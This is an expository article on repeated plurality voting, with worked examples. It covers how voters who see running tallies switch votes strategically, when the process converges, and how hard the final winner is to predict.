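# Repeated plurality voting with visible tallies: convergence, strategic desertion and the quality of the winner

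## The model: voters, tallies and changes of vote

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In repeated plurality voting, which researchers usually call iterative voting, everyone can see how many votes each candidate has after the first ballot, and any voter may then switch to another candidate. The result is final only when nobody wants to switch any more. Iterative voting is part of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision, and its study takes most of its tools from game theory.

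The formal study of repeated plurality voting began with *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (2010), in which Meir, Polukarov and colleagues asked under what conditions voters who can see the tallies and change their votes reach a point where none of them wants to change again.

### A committee of six

Suppose that six people must choose one of three candidates, A, B and C, and that they rank them as follows.

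| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 and 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 and 6 | C | B | A |

The *running tally* is the number of votes each candidate has at the current moment, shown to all voters. A tally of 2–3–1 means two votes for A, three for B and one for C. Small groups often produce ties, so the rule needs a way to settle them. In the basic version of the model a fixed order of the candidates, known in advance, does this. Here the order is alphabetical, so A wins any tie that includes A. (Meir and colleagues also examine a lottery among the tied candidates. That complicates matters, since a ranking alone does not settle whether a voter would sooner have their second choice for certain or a coin toss between their first and third.)

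At the *truthful start*, every voter votes for their favourite. The tally is 2–2–2 and A wins on the tie-break. A is therefore the *truthful winner*, although four of the six voters rank A last.

Voter 5 can change the result by switching from C to B, which makes the tally 2–3–1 and B the winner. Voter 5 prefers B to A, so the switch is a *better reply*, meaning a change of vote that immediately produces a winner the voter prefers to the current one. Voter 6 has the same ranking but no reason to switch after voter 5 does, because B would win either way. A voter who cannot improve the result keeps their current vote.

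The committee has now reached a *stable profile*, a set of votes that no voter wants to change alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Voters 1 and 2 already vote for A and can do no more for A by themselves. If voter 3, 4 or 5 left B, A would win, and all three prefer B to A. Voter 6 could change the winner only by voting for A, their last choice. Only A and B are still *potential winners*, meaning the current winner and any candidate who would win with one more vote. A third vote would bring A level with B and give A the tie-break, but a second vote for C would not make C the winner.

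A voter sometimes has several better replies. Suppose the committee had started with voters 1 and 3 voting for A, 2 and 4 for B, and 5 and 6 for C. The tally is again 2–2–2 and A wins. Voter 3, who ranks A last, can elect B (1–3–2) or C (1–2–3) by switching. Both switches are better replies, but voter 3 prefers B to C, so only the vote for B is a *best reply*, one that elects the voter's most preferred candidate among those the voter can make win.

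A voter can also change the result indirectly. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 vote for A and the rest for B, so that the tally is 3–3–0 and A wins the tie. Voter 3 can make B win by switching to B, or by switching to C, which makes the tally 2–3–1. The switch to B is a *direct reply* because the voter votes for the new winner, while the switch to C is indirect. The 2010 paper included directness in its definition of a best reply, and Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2016), in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, later separated the two ideas. The distinction matters a good deal for whether the process ends.

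Voter 5's switch to B is a strategic vote, a vote for someone other than the voter's favourite in order to get a better result. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that under every deterministic rule based on rankings, some voter can sometimes get a better winner by misstating their preferences, provided that at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result. Switching to another such rule can change when strategic voting helps, but cannot prevent it altogether.

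### Why a single round predicts almost nothing

If voters are strategic, we can model a plurality election as a game played once, but its Nash equilibria are of little help because there are far too many of them.

Change the committee's preferences so that all six members rank C last, and suppose that all six nevertheless vote for C. The tally is 0–0–6. A voter who defects to A makes it 1–0–5, and C still wins. Nobody can gain by moving alone, so the election of a candidate whom everyone detests is a stable profile. The same holds for any group of three or more, since C keeps at least two votes against the defector's one. (With two voters a defection would produce a tie, and the tie-break could then unseat C.)

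A profile is stable whenever the winner leads every rival by at least three votes, with unanimity as the extreme case, because a voter who moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by only two. Six voters can distribute their votes among three candidates in 729 ways. In 129 of these, 43 for each candidate, the leader is at least three votes ahead, so any of the three can win in equilibrium whatever the voters' preferences.

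Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) observe in *Trembling toward Duverger* that most voters in a finite election are not *pivotal*, meaning that they cannot change the winner with a single vote. A voter who cannot affect the result is indifferent between all ballots. Researchers have tried to break this indifference in several ways, such as assuming that voters slightly prefer honesty or slightly fear that other ballots may change.

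Another repair is to make voting slightly costly and let people abstain, which Desmedt and Elkind (2010) analysed in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, with a lottery to settle ties. The unanimous vote for C is no longer an equilibrium, since any one of the six could stay at home without changing the result. But the repair also removes nearly all the other equilibria. A candidate can now win outright in an equilibrium without randomised votes only if every voter ranks that candidate first. All other such equilibria are exact ties and, with a fixed number of candidates and random preferences, the chance that any exists falls towards zero as the electorate grows. Some strange equilibria survive, such as one in which four voters all rank A first but split two and two between B and C. None of them can elect A alone, and a voter who switched to A would hand victory to whichever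 of B and C that voter likes less.

### Starting from truthful votes

Another approach is to model voting as repeated and ask which of the stable profiles voters can reach if they start with truthful votes and then revise them.

Under these assumptions, candidate C, whom every voter ranks last, can never win. Nobody votes for C at the truthful start, so C is not the initial winner. Every later change of vote produces a winner whom the moving voter prefers to the previous one, and no voter prefers C to any other candidate. The unanimous vote for C is still a stable profile, but no path leads to it from the truthful start.

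The argument depends on the assumption that people begin by voting truthfully. Meir and colleagues defend this assumption on two grounds. Voters who are unsure what others want know little beyond their own preferences, and even well-informed voters lose nothing by voting truthfully at first if they can change their vote later. The second reason is perhaps too simple, since an early vote may influence what others do, but it holds for voters who do not think that far ahead.

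A truthful start can also lead to more than one possible winner. In the original committee, suppose voter 3 reacts before voter 5. Voter 3 ranks A last and cannot elect B alone, so switches from B to C. The tally becomes 2–1–3, C wins, and this profile is also stable. The winner is B or C depending only on who moves first, although four of the six voters prefer B to C.

### What the model stands for, and what it assumes

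Meir (2017), in *Iterative Voting*, a survey of the field, names three settings that resemble the model:

- committees whose members may revise their votes or hold non-binding straw votes first;
- online polls on services such as Doodle, where people choose a meeting time, can see earlier votes and can log in again to change their own;
- political campaigns in which successive opinion polls prompt voters to reconsider.

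The model fits the first two cases best. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis suits small groups, because repeated voting is easier to organise with few participants and because convergence matters only when ties and near-ties are common. In a large electorate, a single voter can hardly ever change the result, so the truthful starting votes are nearly always stable and no one has reason to switch. Applying the model to opinion polls therefore requires adjusting what it assumes voters believe about the tally.

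The basic model gives each voter one vote and fixed preferences, and it makes four assumptions about behaviour. The committee at 2–1–3, with C in the lead, illustrates two of them. Voters 1 and 2 rank C last and would both prefer B. If they moved to B together, the tally would be 0–3–3 and B would win the tie. They do not, because voters in the model *act alone*. They make no agreements, either because they distrust each other or because they cannot communicate. Voter 1 could still move to B without an agreement (1–2–3), and voter 2 would then do better to follow. That does not happen either, because voters are *short-sighted*. Each treats the current change as if it were the last, and voter 1's move alone would not change the winner.

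Meir defends the assumption that voters are short-sighted, which may seem to underrate their intelligence, by arguing that they do not know each other's preferences or who will move next and so have no reliable basis for a forecast. This argument is persuasive for strangers in an online poll, but less so for a committee whose members have worked together for years.

The third assumption is that voters *know the exact tally*, though later models allow for voters who are unsure of it. The last is that voters *move one at a time*, in no prescribed order. Meir and colleagues imposed this restriction because simultaneous changes can go on forever. An online poll in which people log in at different moments comes close to meeting it, but a published opinion poll does not, since thousands of people may react to it at once.

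### Voting once, with foresight

An older line of research, easily confused with this one, also has people voting in turn, but each voter votes only once, in a fixed order. Each sees the ballots already cast and knows the preferences of everyone still to come. The usual example is a roll call in a legislature. Such voters can reason backwards. The last voter's choice is easy to predict in every possible situation, so the second-to-last voter can take it into account, and so on back to the first.

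With two candidates this foresight is harmless. Desmedt and Elkind showed that voters either support their favourite or abstain, and the candidate preferred by the majority wins. With three candidates the results can be bizarre. In one of their examples, three voters with the ranking A, C, B vote first, followed by two with the ranking B, C, A and then two with the ranking C, B, A. A lottery settles ties, and every voter prefers a lottery between their first and third choices to getting their second choice for certain.

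If all three supporters of A voted for A, B would win outright. So the first of them abstains and the other two vote for A. One supporter of B then votes for B, while the other votes for A, their last choice. A now has three votes, and C cannot catch up with only two supporters left to vote. Those two must vote for B to stop A from winning outright, and the election ends in a tie between A and B. C loses, although a majority prefers C to A and a majority prefers C to B.

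Short-sighted voters who use direct replies never switch to their last choice, because a direct reply elects the candidate voted for and nobody gains by electing their last choice.

Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Stackelberg Voting Games*, found similar trouble under many voting rules, for any number of voters from five upwards. They constructed preferences under which the foresighted winner is among the bottom two candidates of almost every voter. In their simulations, however, more voters on average preferred the foresighted winner to the truthful one than the reverse, so these paradoxes are possible but not typical.

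This kind of foresight also takes a lot of computation. Elkind (2026) proved in *Subgame-Perfect Nash Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstention* that predicting the winner is PSPACE-complete in a variant where each voter may vote only for candidates near the top of their own ranking. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists expect that no fast general method for solving them exists. The unrestricted case, which Desmedt and Elkind raised in 2010, is only partly resolved.

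Backward reasoning hardly arises in repeated voting. Meir points out that even fully rational voters would have no last voter to reason back from, because they vote in no fixed order.

The committee of six settled after one change of vote, but it is not obvious that short-sighted revision must always stop. Voter 5 deserted C while voter 6, with identical preferences, stayed, so it is also unclear when a voter gives up on an unpopular favourite, especially without knowing the exact tally. The committee replaced A, whom four members ranked last, with either B or C, but whether the final winner is generally better or worse than the truthful winner depends on the preferences, the order of moves and the meaning of "better".

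## Convergence when voters move one at a time

In *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, Kavner and Xia (2021) give an example in which the order of moves decides both who wins and how long the process takes. Nine voters choose among A, B and C, and ties again go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | C | B |
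| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | A | C |
| 7, 8 and 9 | C | B | A |

When all voters start by voting truthfully, the tally is 3–3–3 and A wins on the tie-break. A is the favourite of voters 1, 2 and 3. Voter 6 prefers only B to A and already votes for B. The other five voters rank A last, and any one of them can unseat A.

Suppose voter 7 moves first, from C to B. The tally becomes 3–4–2, B wins, and the process ends. Voters 1, 2 and 3 rank B last, but they already vote for A, and none of them alone can lift C past B. Voters 8 and 9 would rather have C, but C is now too far behind. Voter 7 also prefers C, but returning to C would make A the winner again.

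If voter 4 moves first instead, from B to C, the tally is 3–2–4 and C wins. Voter 6 ranks C last and cannot make B win, so she moves to A. That makes the tally 4–1–4, and A wins the tie. Voter 5, B's only remaining voter, ranks A last and moves to C. C wins again at 4–0–5, and no voter can then get a result they prefer, because everyone who prefers A to C already votes for A.

Voters 8 and 9 could take the place of voter 7, and voters 4 and 5 could swap roles, so there are five paths in all. Three end with B winning after one move, two end with C winning after three moves, and none keeps A as the winner. Six of the nine voters prefer C to B, yet C loses whenever one of C's own supporters moves first. Voter 7 would have done better by waiting for voter 4 or 5 to move, which short-sighted voters do not do.

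### Why direct replies must come to an end

Every move in this example was a direct reply. Meir and colleagues proved that any sequence of direct replies ends, whatever the starting votes and the order of moves, provided that every voter has one vote and a fixed order settles ties. The proof rests on the fact that once a voter deserts a losing candidate, that candidate can never win again. Their 2010 paper had shown that the sequence ends only for direct replies that were also best replies.

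To see why, say that one candidate is *ahead of* another if they have more votes, or the same number of votes and the tie-break in their favour. Suppose W is winning when a voter switches from a losing candidate L to N, who becomes the new winner. Call W's position at this moment the bar. Two candidates, W and N, are now at or above the bar. L was behind W even with that voter's support, so L would still be below the bar with one more vote.

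L could win again only if a single move put L ahead of every other candidate. That move would give L one more vote, which is not enough to reach the bar, and take one vote from one other candidate. Two candidates are at or above the bar, so at least one of them would stay there and beat L.

This obstacle remains after every later move. At each point, either two candidates other than L stand at or above the bar, or one stands at least a full vote above it. Suppose there are two such candidates and a voter leaves one of them. If the voter switches to the other, that candidate is now a full vote above the bar. If the voter switches to a third candidate, the third candidate must now be ahead of the one whose votes did not change, because a direct reply always elects the candidate who receives the vote. Two candidates are then at or above the bar again. The same happens if a lone candidate who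 is a full vote above the bar loses a vote, because this candidate is still at the bar and the new winner is ahead of them. L gains no votes during these moves, since voters who use direct replies switch only to candidates who then win.

Suppose there are *m* candidates and *n* voters. After the first desertion, a losing candidate receives no new votes, so at most *n* voters can leave that candidate, and there can be at most *mn* desertions of losing candidates. A direct reply may also take a vote away from the current winner, when the voter prefers the new winner. Each such move takes the voter up their ranking, so a voter can make at most *m* − 1 of them before deserting a loser again. The process must therefore stop, and Meir and colleagues put the limit at *m*²*n*² moves.

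This limit is very loose. For nine voters and three candidates it is 729 moves, while the longest path in the example has three. Reyhani and Wilson showed in *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules* that if voters use direct replies that are also best replies, the number of moves from any start grows at most in proportion to *mn*.

### The shrinking set of potential winners

In the nine-voter election, all three candidates are potential winners at the start, when everyone votes truthfully. C drops out of this set after voter 7 moves, B drops out after voter 4 moves, and neither returns.

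Reyhani and Wilson proved that this always holds under direct replies. Their definition of a potential winner is slightly wider than the one used so far, because voters may desert the current winner when the starting point is arbitrary. It includes every candidate who would win if one voter switched to them from the current winner, which gives that candidate one more vote and the current winner one fewer.

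For the proof, suppose that a voter switches from X to Y and makes Y the winner, and that Z is then a potential winner, so a further switch from Y to Z would elect Z. Together, the two switches take a vote from X, give one to Z and leave Y's total unchanged. If X was the old winner, a single switch from X to Z would have produced the same tally, so Z was already a potential winner. If X was a losing candidate, the old winner has lost no votes in the two switches, yet Z is ahead of the old winner with one extra vote. That extra vote would therefore have put Z ahead of everybody before the first switch too. In both cases Z was already a potential winner, so a move can remove candidates from the set of potential winners but cannot add any.

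If voters start from their truthful votes and use direct best replies, the narrower definition is enough, and Meir gives a short proof of convergence based on it. At the start, each voter is voting either for their favourite potential winner or for a candidate who is not a potential winner. A voter who backs the current winner therefore prefers no other potential winner and does not move. Because nobody leaves the winner, the score needed to win never falls, and a candidate who is not a potential winner never becomes one. A voter who moves chooses their favourite among the potential winners other than the candidate they are leaving, who stops being a potential winner after losing the vote. The description of the voters at the start therefore still holds after the move.

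Every move is therefore a compromise, in which a voter switches to a candidate lower in their own ranking. Each voter can do this at most *m* − 1 times, so the process ends within *n*(*m* − 1) moves, or 18 for the nine voters.

In *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*, Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues proved a tighter limit, showing that the number of moves grows no faster than *m* + *n* log *m*. When a voter deserts a potential winner, as voter 4 deserted B, that candidate always drops out of contention, so there are fewer than *m* such moves. All other moves come from voters whose candidate has already dropped out. When *k* candidates are still in contention, the next to drop out leaves at most about *n*/*k* voters free to move, and adding up these shares as *k* falls gives roughly *n* log *m*.

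Mousseau and colleagues also observe that the result is settled once only two potential winners remain. Voters still supporting other candidates switch, one at a time, to whichever of the two they prefer whenever that candidate is behind. The first candidate to fall behind with no more voters to gain loses. The candidate preferred by a majority therefore wins, with the tie-break deciding if the voters divide equally. In the nine-voter election, voter 4's move leaves A and C, and C wins because five voters prefer C to A. Voter 7's move leaves A and B, and B wins because six voters prefer B to A.

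With three candidates, then, the first move determines the final winner. It takes a vote from a losing candidate, who drops out of contention, and leaves the truthful winner in a two-way race against the candidate who received the vote. Only two candidates could receive it, so there are at most two possible final winners.

### Indirect replies and a disputed example

Under a fixed tie-break, a voter who can improve the result can get the best available winner by voting for that candidate, so a voter loses nothing by being limited to direct replies. But convergence can fail without this requirement, as Meir and colleagues show with an election in which only two voters ever move. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them C, B, A, and a third voter always votes for A. At the start, voter 1 votes for B and voter 2 for C.

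| Move | Tally (A–B–C) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1–1 | A |
| Voter 2 moves from C to B | 1–2–0 | B |
| Voter 1 moves from B to C | 1–1–1 | A |
| Voter 2 moves from B to C | 1–0–2 | C |
| Voter 1 moves from C to B | 1–1–1 | A |

After four moves everyone is back where they began. All four moves are best replies, but voter 1's are indirect. Voter 1 elects A by moving their vote from the leader to a candidate with too few votes to win, instead of voting for A. That recreates the three-way tie, which lets voter 2 elect their favourite, or second choice, again. If voter 1 had voted for A at 1–2–0, the tally would have been 2–1–0 and the process would have stopped.

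Voter 1 begins this cycle with an insincere vote, for B instead of A. The literature contradicts itself on whether best replies can also cycle from the truthful start. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*, by Meir and colleagues, states that they can. *How Bad is Selfish Voting?*, by Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), repeats this claim from the 2010 paper in its review of earlier work, but then proves a lemma that rules it out. According to the lemma, if everyone starts truthfully and uses best replies, no voter ever deserts the current winner. Every move is then direct and goes from a losing candidate to the new winner.

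Meir and colleagues support their claim with a four-candidate example. A, B and C each have two votes from people who never move. Voters 1 and 3 rank the candidates D, A, B, C, and voter 2 ranks them C, B, A, D. The truthful tally is 2–2–3–2 and C wins. Voter 1 moves from D to B, which makes the tally 2–3–3–1 and elects B on the tie-break. Voter 3 then moves from D to A, which makes the tally 3–3–3–0 and elects A. Voter 1 now votes for B and voter 2 for C in a three-way tie, as at the start of the earlier cycle, which they can repeat forever.

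The problem arises from voter 1's opening move from D to B, which was a better reply but not a best reply. Voter 1 prefers A to B and could have moved to A instead, which would have made the tally 3–2–3–1 and elected A on the tie-break. Nobody could then have improved the result, and the process would have ended at once.

The lemma's proof shows why no repaired example is possible. Suppose that voters do sometimes desert the winner, and consider the first time this happens. The voter leaves A to make C win, and prefers C to A. Their vote for A was therefore not truthful, so they must have moved to A earlier. If they moved from a candidate other than C, then C could not have been one vote from winning, or a best reply would have gone to C rather than A. If they moved from C, they took a vote from C. In both cases, C was not a potential winner after the move to A. Since the set of potential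 winners never gains a member, C cannot be a potential winner now, which contradicts the assumption that the voter can make C win.

For single votes and a fixed tie-break, best replies therefore always converge from the truthful start, even if voters are free to make indirect moves, because from there an indirect move is never a best reply. The disputed example still shows the weaker result that voters who start truthfully but settle for any improvement can cycle. Meir's 2017 survey presents the two-voter cycle only with an insincere start. The argument Meir and colleagues give for a limit of *mn* moves from the truthful start also requires best replies, because it assumes that nobody leaves the winner. In the four-candidate example, voter 1 could make two direct replies, from D to B and then from B to A, deserting B while B was winning.

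### Voters with unequal weights

The convergence proof relies on every move shifting exactly one vote. When voters have different numbers of votes, as in shareholders' meetings and some councils, even direct best replies that start from truthful votes can go on forever.

Meir and colleagues construct an example with three active voters. Voter 1's vote counts once, voter 2's twice and voter 3's three times. Voter 1 ranks the candidates C, D, B, A, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, D, and voter 3 ranks them A, B, C, D. Other voters, who never change their votes, add one vote for B, two for C and three for D. Ties are broken alphabetically.

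| Move | Tally (A–B–C–D) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful start | 3–3–3–3 | A |
| Voter 1 (one vote) moves from C to D | 3–3–2–4 | D |
| Voter 2 (two votes) moves from B to C | 3–1–4–4 | C |
| Voter 3 (three votes) moves from A to B | 0–4–4–4 | B |
| Voter 1 moves from D to C | 0–4–5–3 | C |
| Voter 2 moves from C to B | 0–6–3–3 | B |
| Voter 3 moves from B to A | 3–3–3–3 | A |

The earlier proof fails at the second move. Voter 1 has just deserted C, who was losing. If all voters had equal votes, C could never have led again after that, but voter 2 moves two votes at once, enough to put C back in the lead.

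The cycle depends on the order of moves. If voter 2 had moved first, from B to C, the tally would have been 3–1–5–3 and nobody could have changed the result. Meir and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that with weighted votes and a fixed tie-break some sequence of moves always avoids a cycle, at least from the truthful start. They did prove that if only two voters move and their weights are unequal, they cannot cycle as long as they use direct replies or start truthfully. This holds for any number of other voters whose votes stay fixed. The two soon vote for different candidates, and from then on each new winner must have a higher score than the last.

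### Other ways of settling ties

Settling ties by a fixed order of the candidates is consistent, in that if A beats B and B beats C in a tie, A also beats C. The proofs depend on this consistency. Omer Lev and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed in 2012 that plurality voting can cycle under some deterministic tie-breaking rules, even with only two voters who both start by voting truthfully.

A small example shows why. Voter 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and voter 2 ranks them C, D, A, B. In a tie between two candidates, A beats C, B beats A and D, C beats B, and D beats A and C. With two voters, any disagreement is a tie. At the truthful start the votes are for A and C, and A wins. Voter 2 moves to D, who beats A. Voter 1 moves to B, who beats D. Voter 2 moves back to C, who beats B, and voter 1 moves back to A, who beats C. At each point only one voter can improve the result, and only in one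 way, so no order of moves and no further restriction on replies would stop the process.

A lottery among the tied candidates is a more natural alternative, since it favours no candidate in advance. Meir and colleagues proved that best replies from the truthful start still converge under a lottery, within *nm* moves. Direct replies from other starts may not converge. In their example, three voters attach the following values to four candidates, and each tries to raise the average value of the candidates in the lottery.

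| Voter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

D is every voter's second choice. Voters 1, 2 and 3 start by voting for A, B and D, which produces a lottery among those three. The lottery is worth 11/3 (about 3.7) to voter 2, who can get 4 by moving to D and making it the outright winner. Voter 3 can then do better than 4 by moving from D to C, because a lottery among A, C and D is worth about 4.7 to voter 3. That lottery is worth only about 3.7 to voter 1, who moves to D. Voter 2 then leaves D for B, voter 3 returns to D, and voter 1 goes back to A, which restores the starting position after six moves. Each voter moves to D when a certain win for D is worth more than the current lottery, and leaves when another voter's move makes a better lottery available.

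There is an exit, however. At the start voter 3 could have moved from D to C before voter 2 did anything. The result would be a lottery among A, B and C, worth 10/3 to each of the three, and none of them could improve on it alone. Meir and colleagues proved that with equal votes and a lottery some path of direct replies leads to a stable profile from every start. If chance decides who moves, and every possible move has some fixed probability, the process will therefore end sooner or later. Meir suggests this as part of the explanation for why simulations almost never run into cycles. (With weighted votes and a lottery combined, there may be no stable profile at all.)

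Reyhani and Wilson remove the lottery cycles by making voters more cautious. Their voters move only if the change would be an improvement under any candidate values that agree with their ranking. This means that the chance of electing one of a voter's top *k* candidates must not fall for any *k* and must rise for at least one. Voter 2's opening move to D is ruled out because it gives up a one-in-three chance of electing B, voter 2's favourite. With this restriction, direct best replies converge from any start, but the process may stop at a point where some voter could still gain on average by moving.

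Reyhani and Wilson, and independently Lev and Rosenschein, found that voting also converges under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate, if voters always veto the current winner when they move. Voting may not converge under other scoring rules. Under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, voting that starts from truthful ballots can cycle with only two voters and three candidates.

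### How hard it is to predict the winner

The process stops, but who wins can depend on the order in which voters move. Mousseau and colleagues call a candidate a *possible iterative winner* if at least one order of moves, starting from truthful votes, elects them, and a *necessary iterative winner* if every order does. They assume plurality voting, a fixed tie-break and direct best replies. In the nine-voter election, B and C are both possible winners, so there is no necessary winner.

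With four or more candidates, sometimes none can be ruled out as the final winner. Mousseau and colleagues give an example with five voters, whose rankings are A C D B, B A C D, C B A D, D B A C and D C A B. If everyone votes truthfully, D wins with two votes to one for each of the others, but any of the four can be the final winner.

| Moves, in order | Final tally (A–B–C–D) | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
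| Voter 2 to A | 2–0–1–2 | A |
| Voter 3 to B, voter 5 to A, voter 4 to B | 2–3–0–0 | B |
| Voter 1 to C, voter 4 to B, voter 5 to C | 0–2–3–0 | C |
| Voter 3 to B, voter 1 to D | 0–2–0–3 | D |

The paths on which B and D win both begin with voter 3's move to B. They then differ in whether voter 5 or voter 1 reacts next. Both rank B last, but voter 5 switches from D to A, while voter 1 switches from A to D.

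Such elections exist for every number of candidates from four up, but they seem to be rare. Mousseau and colleagues generated 1,000 elections for each combination of three to five candidates and five to fifteen voters. They drew every ranking at random and kept only elections in which at least one voter wanted to move at the start. Most had a single possible winner, about a fifth had two, and the average number of possible winners was below 1.6 for every combination.

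In many elections, no single voter can change the winner, so nobody can move and the truthful winner is trivially the necessary winner. With three candidates, this holds for 45 of the 66 possible tallies of ten votes and 190 of the 231 possible tallies of twenty votes.

Mousseau and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given candidate is a possible winner is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Here, a proposed solution is a list of moves that supposedly elects the candidate. Checking it only requires following the moves, and the convergence bounds guarantee that the list is not long. Finding the list is hard because each move changes who is still in contention and therefore which moves are available next.

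Recognising a necessary winner is much easier, and Mousseau and colleagues give a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the election. The reason is clearest for a challenger, meaning a potential winner other than the truthful winner. If a challenger can be knocked out of contention, it can happen within the first two moves. Either one of the challenger's own voters may prefer to elect a third candidate straight away, or another voter may first elect a third candidate, after which one of the challenger's voters returns the lead to the truthful winner. If neither can happen, only the challenger and the truthful winner remain in contention, and the result can be determined by counting which of the two is preferred by each voter who favours neither. Confirming that the truthful winner is a necessary winner takes more checks, but these are also quick.

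Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues had shown in 2015 that it is NP-complete to decide whether plurality voters can reach a particular stable profile from the truthful start, as it is to decide whether a particular candidate can win. Meir reports that the question about stable profiles becomes easy if voters have a definite preference about what to do when their vote makes no difference. Rabinovich and colleagues found fast methods for voters who then prefer to be truthful and for voters who then prefer to abstain. In the version with abstention, at most one person is still voting when the process ends.

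These results all concern voters who move one at a time. *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting* (Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs, 2026) proves similar hardness results for plurality voting when groups may move together.

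## When a voter gives up on an unpopular favourite

Voters who know the exact tally move only when a single vote can change the winner. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) starts with an election in which A has 45 votes, B has 40 and C has 15. One of C's supporters ranks the candidates C, B, A. If this voter moves to B, the tally becomes 45–41–14 and A still wins. No other voter can change the winner alone either, so the original profile is stable.

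Yet voters commonly desert candidates who are slipping in the polls, even candidates they still like, as Meir (2015) notes in *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty*. The most likely reason is that they do not trust the tally to be exact. A poll samples only part of the electorate, and committee members may still change their minds. A voter who thinks that A's lead of five might really be zero has a reason to vote for B and hardly any to vote for C.

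### Local dominance

Meir, Lev and Rosenschein turn this idea into a precise rule. The voter sets their own ballot aside and looks at the other 99, which stand at 45–40–14. The voter then treats as possible every tally that can be reached by adding or removing at most *r* votes in total, where *r* measures the voter's doubt. With *r* = 10, the tallies 45–50–14, 35–40–14 and 41–43–17 are all possible, but 45–40–25 is not, because it takes eleven changes. The total number of votes may vary. The voter does not consider how probable each tally is.

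One vote *locally dominates* another if its outcome is at least as good for the voter in every tally they consider possible, and better in at least one. If a voter's current vote is locally dominated, they switch to the dominating vote whose candidate they like best. Otherwise, they keep their current vote.

For the voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A, a vote for B locally dominates a vote for C when *r* = 10. If the other votes stand at 45–45–14, a vote for B elects B, while a vote for C lets A win on the tie-break. C cannot win in any possible tally, so a vote for C never does better than a vote for B, and the voter moves to B. A supporter of C who ranks A second moves to A instead, because the other votes might stand at 45–46–14, where one more vote for A creates a tie that A wins.

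The rule is cautious because a voter switches only if switching cannot backfire in any tally they consider possible. Meir compares it to loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. On this reading, a voter with a high *r* may be poorly informed, or may be stubborn and want stronger evidence before giving up.

### The cutoff

A candidate is a *possible winner* for this voter if they could win with the voter's help. The voter can identify these candidates without checking every possible tally. A trailing candidate does best if all *r* changes are extra votes for them. (Taking votes from the leader works no better, since each change narrows the gap by one either way.) The voter's own ballot adds one more vote. A trailing candidate can therefore win if they are at most *r* + 1 votes behind the leader and would win a tie, or at most *r* votes behind and would lose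 a tie.

This cutoff applies to candidates the voter is not already backing. The voter's current candidate can make up one vote fewer, because the tally already includes the voter's ballot. A candidate exactly at the cutoff can therefore seem hopeless to their own supporters while other voters still consider them viable.

With the level of doubt at *r* = 10, B can win because it is five votes behind, but C cannot because it is thirty behind. Other levels of doubt give different answers for the voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A.

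| Doubt (*r*) | Possible winners | The voter's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | A | stays with C |
| 5 to 30 | A and B | moves to B |
| 31 or more | A, B and C | stays with C |

A voter who trusts the tally to within four votes knows that A has won and has no reason to switch. A voter who thinks the tally could be off by 31 believes the other votes could be 45–40–45, in which case a vote for C elects C, while a vote for B lets A win the tie with C. Only voters between these extremes desert C. For those who rank A second, the range is 6 to 30, because with *r* = 5, B can at most tie with A, and A wins that tie without their help.

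When *r* = 0, the only possible tally is the actual one, and the rule reduces to best replies. When *r* is as large as the electorate, voters learn nothing from the tally. They still avoid voting for their last choice, because such a vote can only elect that candidate or change nothing. The rule excludes little else, because a voter can imagine any other candidate in a close race with the last choice, where only a vote for the last choice's rival averts the worst result.

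Doubt about the tally also helps to justify direct replies. The cycles described earlier arose when voters changed the winner by moving to a candidate who did not then win. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein show that, for any *r* above zero, a vote for the voter's favourite possible winner locally dominates a vote for a candidate who cannot win. The indirect vote might work if the tally is exact, but the direct vote also works in other close races. A voter who leaves a hopeless candidate therefore always moves to their favourite possible winner.

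The exact cutoff depends on how one measures uncertainty about the totals. If every candidate's total may be off by *r* at the same time, the leader can lose *r* votes while a rival gains *r*, and the cutoff becomes 2*r* + 1. With *r* = 10, the cutoff is 21 votes, which is still too low to include C.

### Why desertion comes to an end

Meir, Lev and Rosenschein prove that if all voters have the same *r*, start truthfully and move one at a time, they reach a stable profile within *n*(*m* − 1) moves, the same limit as for exact tallies. For a hundred voters and three candidates, that is at most 200 moves.

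The proof follows the earlier one, with possible winners in place of potential winners. A voter who backs their favourite possible winner stays, because in some possible tally their vote saves the candidate from defeat. Only the supporters of hopeless candidates leave, and they go to their favourite possible winner. As before, the leader never loses a vote, a deserted candidate never recovers, and every voter who moves switches to a candidate they rank lower.

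In the example, each of C's supporters moves at most once, because a second move could only be to their last choice. The winner depends on how they divide between A and B. Suppose eleven of the fifteen rank B second and four rank A second. With *r* = 10, all fifteen leave C, whatever order they move in, and the final tally is 49–51–0. B wins, although no single voter could have changed the result of truthful voting.

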